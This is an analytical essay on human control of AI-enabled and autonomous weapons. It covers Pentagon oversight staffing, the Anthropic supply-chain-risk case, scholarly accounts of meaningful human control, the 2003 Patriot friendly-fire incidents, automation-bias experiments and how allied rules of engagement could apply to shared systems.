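The evidence about the offices that support these teams is more worrying. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during this gap, officials from four organisations had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped to solve. Marine Corps staff also reported that the department's tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary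 models. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter fixing how often it must meet.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten authorised positions in the department's Responsible AI division were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

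GAO did not examine the weapons directive, but its findings are relevant to the directive. Officials must check that an AI-enabled weapon is consistent with the same 2022 plan, and the directive gives the office responsible for that plan a role in writing tests and advising on reviews. The three officials can still refuse to approve a bad weapon, but they will have a harder time recognising one if the staff who should have written the tests were never hired.

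The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the shortage of staff, but had carried out neither by 22 October. The United States allows an outside audit, but no comparable public audit exists for the other six allies, so the study does not show that the United States follows its rules less carefully than they do.

### Can a supplier set a limit that the government has not?

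Anthropic, an American AI company, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Claude models had for a time been the only ones from an AI vendor approved for classified military use. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might prove necessary for defence in future.

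The government refused any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that can exclude a company's products from defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

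The case for letting suppliers limit how their models are used is that a developer may know better than a buyer how often its model mistakes one object for another. Refusing a dangerous use is ordinary caution for an engineer. Such limits matter more when official policy sets no firm minimum for human control. The Pentagon could reply that its directive already requires testing and review, which should catch an unreliable model before it reaches a weapon.

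The government argues that whoever controls the use of force should answer to voters, who can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A commander also cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off halfway through. This argument is strong against a company that keeps the power to intervene after delivery. It is weaker against a restriction that both sides agree on before the sale, because the commander would know about it from the start. Even then, the two sides might disagree in a crisis about whether, say, an automatic interceptor counted as an autonomous weapon.

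OpenAI, a rival company, accepted a different arrangement. Its February 2026 announcement of a Pentagon contract said its models could not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This ban goes no further than the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the ban may exclude few weapons that the Pentagon would otherwise have approved.

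The administration has since tried to settle the matter for all suppliers. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under the June memorandum, companies must get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring.

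An American supplier can still decline to sell, if it can bear the consequences. But it is unlikely to control how the Pentagon uses a model after delivery unless a higher court or Congress changes the legal position. European allies that buy the same software should therefore not count on the supplier's terms of use to keep a person in control of a shared weapon. They would have to write that requirement into their own laws or contracts and make sure it covered updates as well as the version they first tested.

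## Can people control weapons that act faster than they can decide?

People cannot review each target when too many arrive at once. They can still control a fast weapon by deciding beforehand where, when and against what it may fire, but these limits do not replace a person who might notice just before the shot that the target is wrong. Having a person there does not guarantee control either. In 2003 an American missile crew, with about a minute to decide, fired at what their system showed as an incoming missile and killed two British airmen.

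### Four accounts of control and one ambulance

National policies call for human judgment, involvement or control, but they do not settle what a person must know and be able to do. Scholars have offered several answers, which are easiest to compare by applying them to a single case.

An officer sends the loitering munition described in the comparison of national policies to search a square ten kilometres wide for an hour and attack armoured vehicles. The officer has studied recent images of the square, which show enemy tanks and no civilians. Forty minutes after launch, an armoured ambulance with a red cross on its roof drives into the square. The enemy has jammed the radio link, so nobody on the officer's side can see the ambulance. The software classifies it as an armoured vehicle, and the munition destroys it. Did the officer control that strike?

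Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the weapon. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for a user who has accurate information about the weapon, the intended outcome and the surroundings. People must also act in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Roff and Moyes want this control over individual attacks at the tactical level, as well as at higher levels.

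By that standard the officer did not control the strike, because the information about the square was forty minutes old and nobody could intervene. A five-minute search of a single road, launched straight after someone had looked at it, would come much closer to meeting the standard. As with proportionality, it is hard to decide what counts as one attack. If the whole hour-long search counts as one, the officer did exercise judgment over it, and commanders could weaken the requirement by planning longer attacks.

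In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it.

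The munition fails the tracking condition because the officer had a reason to spare ambulances and the software did not respond to the red cross. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on whether the officer or a developer understood that the software could not tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. If engineers improved the software until it reliably held fire for ambulances, the munition could meet the tracking condition with nobody watching, so on this account even a gun that reacts in milliseconds could count as controlled.

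That makes the account attractive to anyone who has to defend a ship, but engineers would have the difficult task of anticipating every fact that should stop an attack. The account is also ambiguous about whose reasons matter. A commander who wanted to terrorise a town could have a weapon that followed this wish perfectly. Such control is worth having only if the system responds to the reasons the commander ought to have.

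Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, starts from how armed forces plan strikes, much as Dutch policy does with its "wider loop". By the time a pilot releases a bomb, perhaps through cloud onto a set of coordinates, other people have made most of the decisions. Ekelhof therefore treats control as spread across an organisation's whole targeting process. In the ambulance case, she would ask who chose this weapon for this square, and whether intelligence staff knew that the road to a field hospital ran through it. If they knew and nobody marked the road as off limits, the organisation can find that failure and correct it.

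This describes real operations better than the image of one person with a finger on a button. The danger is that a dozen people each contribute a little control and none of them knows enough to stop a bad strike. Ekelhof's work also leaves the final check in place. *Meaningful Human Command* draws on it to list elements common to definitions of human control, including a means of intervening, with enough time for the operator to understand the situation.

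*Meaningful Human Command*, by three researchers at Australian universities and one at RAND Australia, proposes dropping the word "control" on the grounds that it implies micromanagement and a radio link that an enemy can cut. Under "mission command", NATO's command philosophy, officers set a purpose and limits and leave the method to their subordinates. The paper would treat machines similarly. Devitt published a different version of the idea in 2023, in which people would write instructions for a system in advance, much as patients write directives for their future medical care.

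The paper's worked example is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed and to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only good detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards. The paper presents this as the system working properly.

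A munition with the same initiative could follow the tanks out of the square, because the officer wanted them destroyed, and attack them in a village that nobody had checked. A weapon needs at least some limits that it cannot relax when it loses contact. The command account also helps little with the ambulance. A human subordinate would know without being told that "destroy the tanks" does not include ambulances, but the munition will spare them only if engineers have designed it to. The command account includes the concession that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. This seems a larger concession than the account allows, since that trust is much of what makes it safe to leave a subordinate alone.

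All four accounts require a well-tested weapon and people who understand it. They differ mainly on whether somebody must still be able to stop the shot in the last few seconds.

### How long does an operator have?

Suppose radar at a base detects attackers 3 kilometres away, and an operator needs 15 seconds to examine each target, compare it with known friendly and civilian traffic, and decide. A drone flying at 50 metres per second arrives in 60 seconds, and a missile flying at 600 metres per second arrives in 5 seconds. If 20 drones arrive together, one operator can review only 4 of them, and a missile would arrive before the operator could finish reviewing it.

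| Attackers | Distance at detection | Speed | Time until arrival | Targets one operator can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drones | 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 s | 4 |
| 20 drones | 15 km | 50 m/s | 300 s | 20 |
| 1 missile | 3 km | 600 m/s | 5 s | 0 |
| 1 missile | 9 km | 600 m/s | 15 s | 1 |

These are upper limits, because the radar needs time to establish a track and an interceptor needs time to reach its target. If those steps take 30 of the 60 seconds, the operator can review only 2 drones.

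Five operators could review all 20 drones in a minute if software divided the work among them without overlap. A single operator would have enough time if radar detected the drones at 15 kilometres, but hills and buildings often hide low-flying drones until they are close. One operator could also approve all 20 within the minute by spending 3 seconds on each, but could hardly assess them in that time.

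The fifteen-second figure is not constant either, because an operator may slow down or make more mistakes when a group of drones suddenly grows. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes University of Southampton experiments on this. Participants, who were members of the public recruited online, had to identify the colour of a drone that had disappeared and rate their own workload. The swarm changed size in small steps in one study and in larger jumps in another. Such studies can show how workload changes with swarm size, but an air force cannot use them to determine how many armed drones to assign to a trained officer.

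When there is not enough time to review every target, the gun's default determines what happens to the rest. The operator in the example does the same amount of work under either default, approving or rejecting 4 targets. If the gun needs approval for each shot, it does not fire at the other 16, which may hit the base. If the gun fires unless the operator stops it, it engages those 16 without human review, and one of them could be a friendly aircraft.

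This argument from speed is strongest for defenders, because the attacker sets their timetable. The officer with the loitering munition usually has more time. A parked tank will still be there in 15 seconds, and if it drives off, the attacker loses only an opportunity, while a defender who reacts too late could lose a ship. Time can be short in an attack too, for instance when jamming is about to cut the link, but it is much harder to argue that the officer had no time to look. Speed alone is therefore a good reason to automate a close-in gun but a fairly poor reason to let a munition choose among vehicles on a road.

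### What limits set in advance can replace

Even when nobody can review individual targets, a commander can limit where a weapon operates, for how long, what types of target it may attack and how many times. Another hypothetical example shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass through the ten-kilometre square in an hour, spread evenly, and the software mistakes 1 in 50 for an armoured vehicle. If the army has enough munitions overhead to strike everything the software picks out, it should expect two wrongful strikes.

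Cutting the search to 15 minutes reduces the expected number of wrongful strikes to 0.5. Also halving the width of the square cuts its area to a quarter and the expected number to about 0.125, or one wrongful strike in eight such missions. The software is no more accurate than before, but it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Sending a single munition limits a mission to at most one wrongful strike, which matters if a software fault would make it misread a whole convoy. Narrowing the target type can help even more, because a munition that attacks only a particular military radar signal would not attack ordinary trucks.

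These limits can replace some of an operator's judgment about each target. They work best in simple surroundings, such as a patch of sea with no other traffic, and they depend on the weapon keeping to them. An enemy who feeds false satellite signals to a munition may make it fly outside the square while its software still places it inside.

Advance limits cannot replace a person who notices a change. The ambulance entered the area after the officer had looked, within the permitted hour, and it roughly matched the target type. Soldiers who climb out of a tank with their hands up after the officer has looked face the same danger. A shorter search makes such events less likely, but it does not protect an ambulance that still arrives during the search. Advance limits also repeat their authors' mistakes. If a staff officer defines a target profile too broadly, every weapon that uses it has the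 same fault.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show what can happen when people operate a fast system whose target profile is too broad. Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. Its crews were in Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

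In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Its crew checked for the electronic reply that identifies a friendly aircraft, received none, and fired.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide rather than just the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the airmen no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second,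 simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

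US Central Command, which ran the war, stressed different points. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators blamed the failed identification equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The two inquiries are compatible, and together they are worrying because a person fired the missile within the rules, but the people who wrote the criteria, the rules and the training had left that person very little chance of deciding correctly. Roff and Moyes's second premise describes this situation well. The eight factors also support Ekelhof's view, since several arose long before the crew saw anything on their screen.

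On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile. The centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile.

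More people took part in this decision than in the one about the Tornado, and their involvement made them more confident in the wrong conclusion. Two reports are good confirmation only if any errors in them would probably have different causes. Two Patriot batteries tracking the same aircraft may not meet that condition, nor would two allies whose drones run the same recognition software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, since crews had engaged all nine that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped every one. But coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. With that many flights, a hypothetical system that detected all nine missiles and misread only 1 friendly flight in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms. For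 a crew with no other information, the chance that any given alarm was a friendly aircraft would be almost one in three.

The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to conditions over Iraq, and called for more "operator oversight and control". This was sensible, but oversight alone would not have been enough to protect the Tornado. The Patriot crew also needed the missing codes, a better radio connection and a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

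### How readily do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and an operator who has it will let a weapon make mistakes. In the opposite error, algorithm aversion, operators reject a machine's advice when they should follow it, so they will switch off a weapon that works.

The largest experiment in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

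Participants with some background in AI relied on the AI system most. They had a 25 per cent predicted chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. The percentages cover both good and bad advice, so they measure how much the system influenced participants, not how often it misled them.

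In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer. After they adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted chance of following the AI system's wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Before adjustment, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, but these totals also include rounds in which the advice was correct.

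The cadets also paid more attention than the public to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when the adviser was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. An armed force should want the cadets' response, provided the label is accurate. If NATO's planned badges for tested products turned out to be misleading, they might mislead careful officers most.

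The reported rates at which cadets and the public rejected correct advice, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, probably overstate their aversion to AI advice. The totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice, so the count of people who "rejected" correct advice seems to include those who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

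The experiment has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, all from one country, and took the survey three years after the comparison group, by which time many people had become familiar with AI chatbots. They were also better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice against the comparison group's 52 per cent, although the adjusted figures allow for this. The experiment tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they failed to act when a system gave no warning. It also did not reproduce the exhaustion and danger of working under missile attack.

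Civilian studies also suggest that automation bias depends heavily on the participants and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their own job. The count covers quite different studies and is not a combined estimate, but it is a good reason not to assume that officers behave like paid online workers.

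Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. The Patriot crew were fully trained, and part of their training was to trust the system. Training can evidently reduce or instil the bias, depending on what it teaches. Reliable equipment makes the bias harder to prevent, because operators who see a system succeed hundreds of times have little reason to keep checking it. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

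Researchers have also begun to study people who supervise a machine that is already acting. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched videos of drone flights. After an alarm, they watched for ten seconds, then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. In some conditions, software had disabled some of the actions. In the final round, every action led to a crash. The study is about how responsible people feel, but a round like the last one would be useful in weapons trials, because an operator can have working controls and enough time and still have no option that prevents the harm.

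None of these experiments involved a weapon that selected targets by itself. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and they discuss software that recommends targets, drones that home in by themselves, and swarms separately. The research so far is much better on operators who act on bad advice than on supervisors who fail to act, which is the usual mistake in supervising an autonomous weapon.

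### People misidentify targets too

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the alternative is a tired and frightened person, and they have many examples of human error. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In September 2016 an American-led coalition trying to attack Islamic State bombed forces aligned with the Syrian government. The Department of Defense (2016) attributed the misidentification to a reasonable reading of what was known "on the compressed timeline" of such a strike.

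In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had little grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

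In March 2026, CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets during the war with Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If they were right, a pilot on board made the same kind of error as the Patriot crews.

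These cases show that a decision is not safe just because a human makes it, but they do not show that a machine would have done better. They are all failures, and there is no count of how often a person looked at a target and rightly held fire. Human error also can't be fully separated from equipment failure in these cases. Aboard the Gettysburg, as in the Patriot battery, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was unreliable and the crew had lost some of their information about the airspace. An autonomous weapon given the same data might have fired sooner.

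A fair test would give crews and software the same sensor data, the same amount of time and the same mix of threats, friendly aircraft and civilians. The organisers would randomly assign crews to approve each shot, to supervise a weapon that fires unless they stop it, or to set limits beforehand and then leave the weapon alone. Another group would work without automated classification. The organisers would count both wrongful shots and missed threats for every group, because anyone can reduce one by accepting more of the other. They would need to repeat the trial with jammed links, broken identification equipment and situations the developers had never seen.

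The main obstacle is that the worst mistakes are rare. If a system makes no wrongful shot in 3,000 independent opportunities, its operators can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A force that flies 41,000 sorties in a month could still make dozens of errors at that rate. Averages would also hide that a crew's lapse usually affects one battery on one night, while a fault in shared software can appear in every ally's weapon at once.

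Simulators can run thousands of trials cheaply, but they can't reproduce the fear crews feel in combat. Armed forces could begin by reconstructing what the Patriot crews saw in 2003 and mixing it with hundreds of tracks from ordinary flights and real missiles. They could then show the mix to crews and software that have never encountered the 2003 case.

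## Whose rules apply when allies share one system?

In today's coalitions, each government's limits apply to its own forces, so the country that owns a weapon normally makes the final decision on firing it. This works well when one country's crew finds, checks and attacks a target, but less well when one ally's radar sends data to another's weapon through a third's network. The weapon may then fire under conditions that the radar's owner would have refused. NATO has published no rule for settling that disagreement in advance.

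### How coalitions live with different rules

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. The North Atlantic Council approves them for NATO operations. A member with stricter laws or more cautious politics can then add caveats for its own troops, as several did in Afghanistan.

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), governments also limit the authority they give NATO commanders over their units, for example by function, time or place. No officer can delegate more authority than the government transferred. If the Netherlands lent a frigate only for surveillance in the Baltic, a NATO admiral could move it around the Baltic but could not order it to fire at a target ashore.

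According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the Council approves broad categories of target, and the operation plan names the commanders who may approve an engagement. Sensitive targets need approval from NATO's strategic level, national authorities, or both.

In coalition air operations, the country that supplies an aircraft also checks its targets. Jacobsen and Andersen (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, describe coalitions in which a central American headquarters assigns targets to jets from several countries. Before a jet strikes, a team from its own country, known as the red card holders, must approve the target. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, the team asks whether it may strike, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available.

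All of these arrangements depend on somebody having time to object. Diplomats negotiate the rules of engagement before an operation and have to confer again to change them. A caveat protects a government only if an officer notices that an order breaches it. A red card holder has to study the target. Air planning usually leaves time for these checks because it has six phases, from strategy to assessment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations*. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a hurried strike from an American operations centre in the Middle East in which a drone launched its missile about 15 minutes after the alert. An attentive officer could object in that time, but not in the few seconds that missile defence may allow.

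### Britain's refusal over Iran

A dispute in early 2026 shows what a refusal can achieve. According to Drone Wars UK (2026), Britain refused in February to let American forces use its bases against Iran. It then authorised certain bases for "specific and limited defensive action", and American aircraft flew strikes from Fairford in Gloucestershire. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, questions how far Britain can verify and control what the Americans do from there.

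The refusal worked because the Americans needed a runway on British soil and ministers could decide before any aircraft took off. The later condition is harder to enforce because "defensive" might cover a strike on a missile launcher that is about to fire, or on the factory that makes the launchers. Once an aircraft has left Fairford, its American crew and their commanders decide how to apply the word. Britain would struggle to stop a strike it objected to at that point, though it could block the next flight.

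### Oktenli's argument and proposals

Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, criticises NATO for standardising machines but not authority. He bases this on strikes that several systems carry out together, as in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. A decoy might draw fire from air defences, a loitering munition might destroy those defences, and a person might confirm a follow-up attack. If the parts of such a chain belong to allies with different rules, the software does not check whose rules apply at each step. A cautious government could discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade.

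A coalition has a commander to make decisions, but Oktenli argues that autonomous systems are useful partly because they act faster than a commander can, and that NATO's targeting process is built for the slower pace. This is only partly right, because allies have long managed some very fast decisions. NATO's targeting doctrine leaves self-defence outside the process and has a separate category, "combat engagement", for fights too immediate for normal targeting. Soldiers in those fights still follow the agreed rules of engagement.

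Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, which sets out a more detailed scheme similar to Oktenli's, explains that when people fired the weapons, "authority travelled with the human". A Danish gunner applied Danish rules to every shot, so no technical standard had to record them. When software fires instead, somebody has to put the rules into the system beforehand.

Oktenli therefore wants each state to declare its threshold for using force in machine-readable form before allies field a shared system. A declaration might permit the system to fire at uncrewed aircraft within 2 kilometres of a base, but require an officer's approval before it fires at anything with a crew. Writing the declaration would force governments to be more precise than many would like, because software cannot apply terms such as "appropriate" or "imminent" until someone defines them.

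Comparing the declarations would also be difficult. The Geopolitical Monitor scheme sorts national rules into levels and works out which are equivalent, but it describes Britain as keeping a human in or on the loop for lethal decisions. British policy since 2022 also accepts limits that people set in advance. Even this carefully worked-out proposal makes Britain look stricter than it is, and a coalition's staff working in a hurry could make the same mistake.

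Under Oktenli's second proposal, the shared system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which threshold it had applied at the moment of action. The log would help investigators establish who was responsible for an unlawful strike. Governments may not want to show allies their classified logs, so Geopolitical Monitor suggests that each country keep its own log and give the others a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anybody edited the entries. The hash could show that a log was unaltered, but not that the original entries were correct.

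Finally, Oktenli wants coalition exercises to rehearse disagreements about thresholds, so that officers discover a conflict before a war does it for them.

### Three allies, a host country and twenty drones

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Three allies guard an air base in a fourth country. Ally A's radar detects a small aircraft 3 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 50 metres per second, so it will arrive in 60 seconds. Ally B's network passes the track to ally C's launcher, which fires interceptors. The launcher needs 2 seconds per target and must finish within 50 seconds of detection, 10 seconds before the aircraft arrives.

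Ally A requires an officer to approve each engagement, which takes 15 seconds. Ally B allows a weapon to fire by itself inside an approved area, here anywhere within 2 kilometres of the base. The aircraft enters that area after 20 seconds. Ally C treats the shot as defence of its own soldiers and would fire at once. The coalition commander has ordered the launcher to follow B's rule. The host country wants its air traffic controllers to confirm that no civilian flight has strayed towards the base, which takes 40 seconds however many aircraft there are.

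| Whose rule governs | When the launcher may fire at a single aircraft | How many it can engage if 20 arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| The firing state's (C) | At once | 20 |
| The strictest of the three allies' | After 20 seconds | 3 |
| The commander's | After 20 seconds | 15 |
| The host state's | After 40 seconds | 5 |

Neither ally's rule is simply stricter than the other, because A's limits who decides and B's limits where the weapon may fire. A's officer might approve a shot at 2.5 kilometres that B forbids. Applying the "strictest" rule therefore means applying both, so the launcher has to wait for the officer's approval and for the aircraft to enter the circle. This takes no longer than following the commander's rule when there is one aircraft, but if there are twenty, a single officer can approve only three in time.

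Using the firing state's rule is closest to current practice. NATO already does something similar in cyberspace, where allies keep control of their national capabilities throughout NATO operations. But A's radar would contribute to strikes that A forbids. A coalition could also send every difficult target to the ally with the loosest rule, and that rule would then become the coalition's in practice.

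Following the commander's rule gives everyone a single order to follow, but a commander has only the authority that governments have given them. The commander can tell C to wait before firing its launcher, although C may still insist on its right of self-defence. Any condition that A attached to the use of its radar also remains in force. If A lent the radar only for engagements that an officer approves, the commander has to get approval each time or do without the radar.

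The host country also has a strong claim, since the allies are there with its consent and the debris will fall on its citizens. But some operations have no host country, such as those of a fleet on the high seas, and others may have two, such as a drone flight across a border.

None of these rules can make an unlawful strike lawful. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon. On that view, a person or the system still has to check what the aircraft is, even inside B's approved area.

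### What the strictest rule would cost

In the example, applying the strictest rule lets 17 of the 20 aircraft through. If the allies assigned five officers to divide the tracks among them, the launcher could engage 12. Checking each track takes time, but an officer may notice that one is a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment, like the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Under C's rule, the launcher would fire at such an aircraft immediately.

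C might not accept the default. NATO's targeting procedures do not limit necessary and proportional force to defend personnel, and few governments would let an ally's policy stop their soldiers from protecting themselves. Geopolitical Monitor's scheme therefore lets the allies negotiate different requirements for different actions. One country's authorisation could be enough to intercept a "confirmed inbound threat". Attacking a type of target the allies had already vetted could require a majority, and attacking any other type could require unanimity.

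That is better than one strict rule for everything, because defenders usually have less time to decide than attackers. But an exception for self-defence would still have let the Patriot crew fire at the Tornado. Allies would still need to agree on what evidence "confirmed" requires, and whose sensor has to supply it.

The strictest rule also gives C a reason to leave the shared system. Suppose C's own radar detects the aircraft only at 1.5 kilometres. The launcher would have 20 seconds to fire and could engage 10 aircraft under C's rule, but only 3 using A's radar under A's rule. C's officers would be tempted to disconnect A's radar, which would halve the base's warning distance. A might disconnect it first, to avoid taking part in strikes it could not approve.

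To keep the link, A could declare a looser threshold than it really has, for instance by counting one officer's glance at the whole group as approval of all twenty engagements. The declarations would then look compatible even though the allies still disagreed, and A's parliament might learn of the disagreement only after an accident. Separate declarations for defence and attack would reduce this temptation, because A could relax its rule for incoming drones without relaxing it for vehicles on a road.

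Enemies could exploit the rules as well. NATO's operations doctrine warns that adversaries already know its thresholds for lethal force and operate below them, or take positions near hospitals and civilians. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli adds that an enemy could provoke different allies' systems and learn their rules from the responses. Yet he recommends that allies publish profiles of what their systems are authorized to do, which would help an enemy unless the published versions left out the exact limits.

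A shared strict rule would at least stop an enemy from picking out the ally whose weapons are slowest to fire. But an enemy who learned that every shot needed approval would know to send more drones than the officers could review. Jamming might achieve the same result with fewer drones. Under Geopolitical Monitor's scheme, a weapon that loses contact with the coalition falls back to the most cautious level its standing orders permit. That is sensible for a munition searching for targets, but it could leave a base with its slowest defence just as an attack begins.

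### What exists and what is only proposed

Allies already have ways to connect their systems, and human arrangements for handling different rules. STANAG 4586 lets one ally's control station operate another's drone, and the AUKUS partners have steered one another's vessels. Global Security Review reports that in February 2026 the partners tested about thirty autonomous systems on Australia's east coast, and that a one-way attack munition carried out a live strike. Individual weapons can also enforce their owners' limits on area and time, but governments still rely on people to apply caveats and refuse targets.

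There is no public evidence of a fielded system that compares allies' thresholds, applies the strictest and records its choice. In a June 2026 article about enforcing limits on autonomous systems, Oktenli himself wrote of a need to move "from policy language to fielded mechanism". The US Air Force's headquarters has offered the problem to researchers as an open question, which suggests that it has no working answer. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, it asks how a coalition that constantly recombines its sensors and weapons can account for different national rules, and what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system.

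Plans for linking allied forces nevertheless assume that somebody will find one. JAPCC's *Technology and Trust* discusses CJADC2, an American-led effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. A decision's "authority level" will partly determine whether a person or software makes it. Software can sort decisions this way only after the allies have defined those levels for it.

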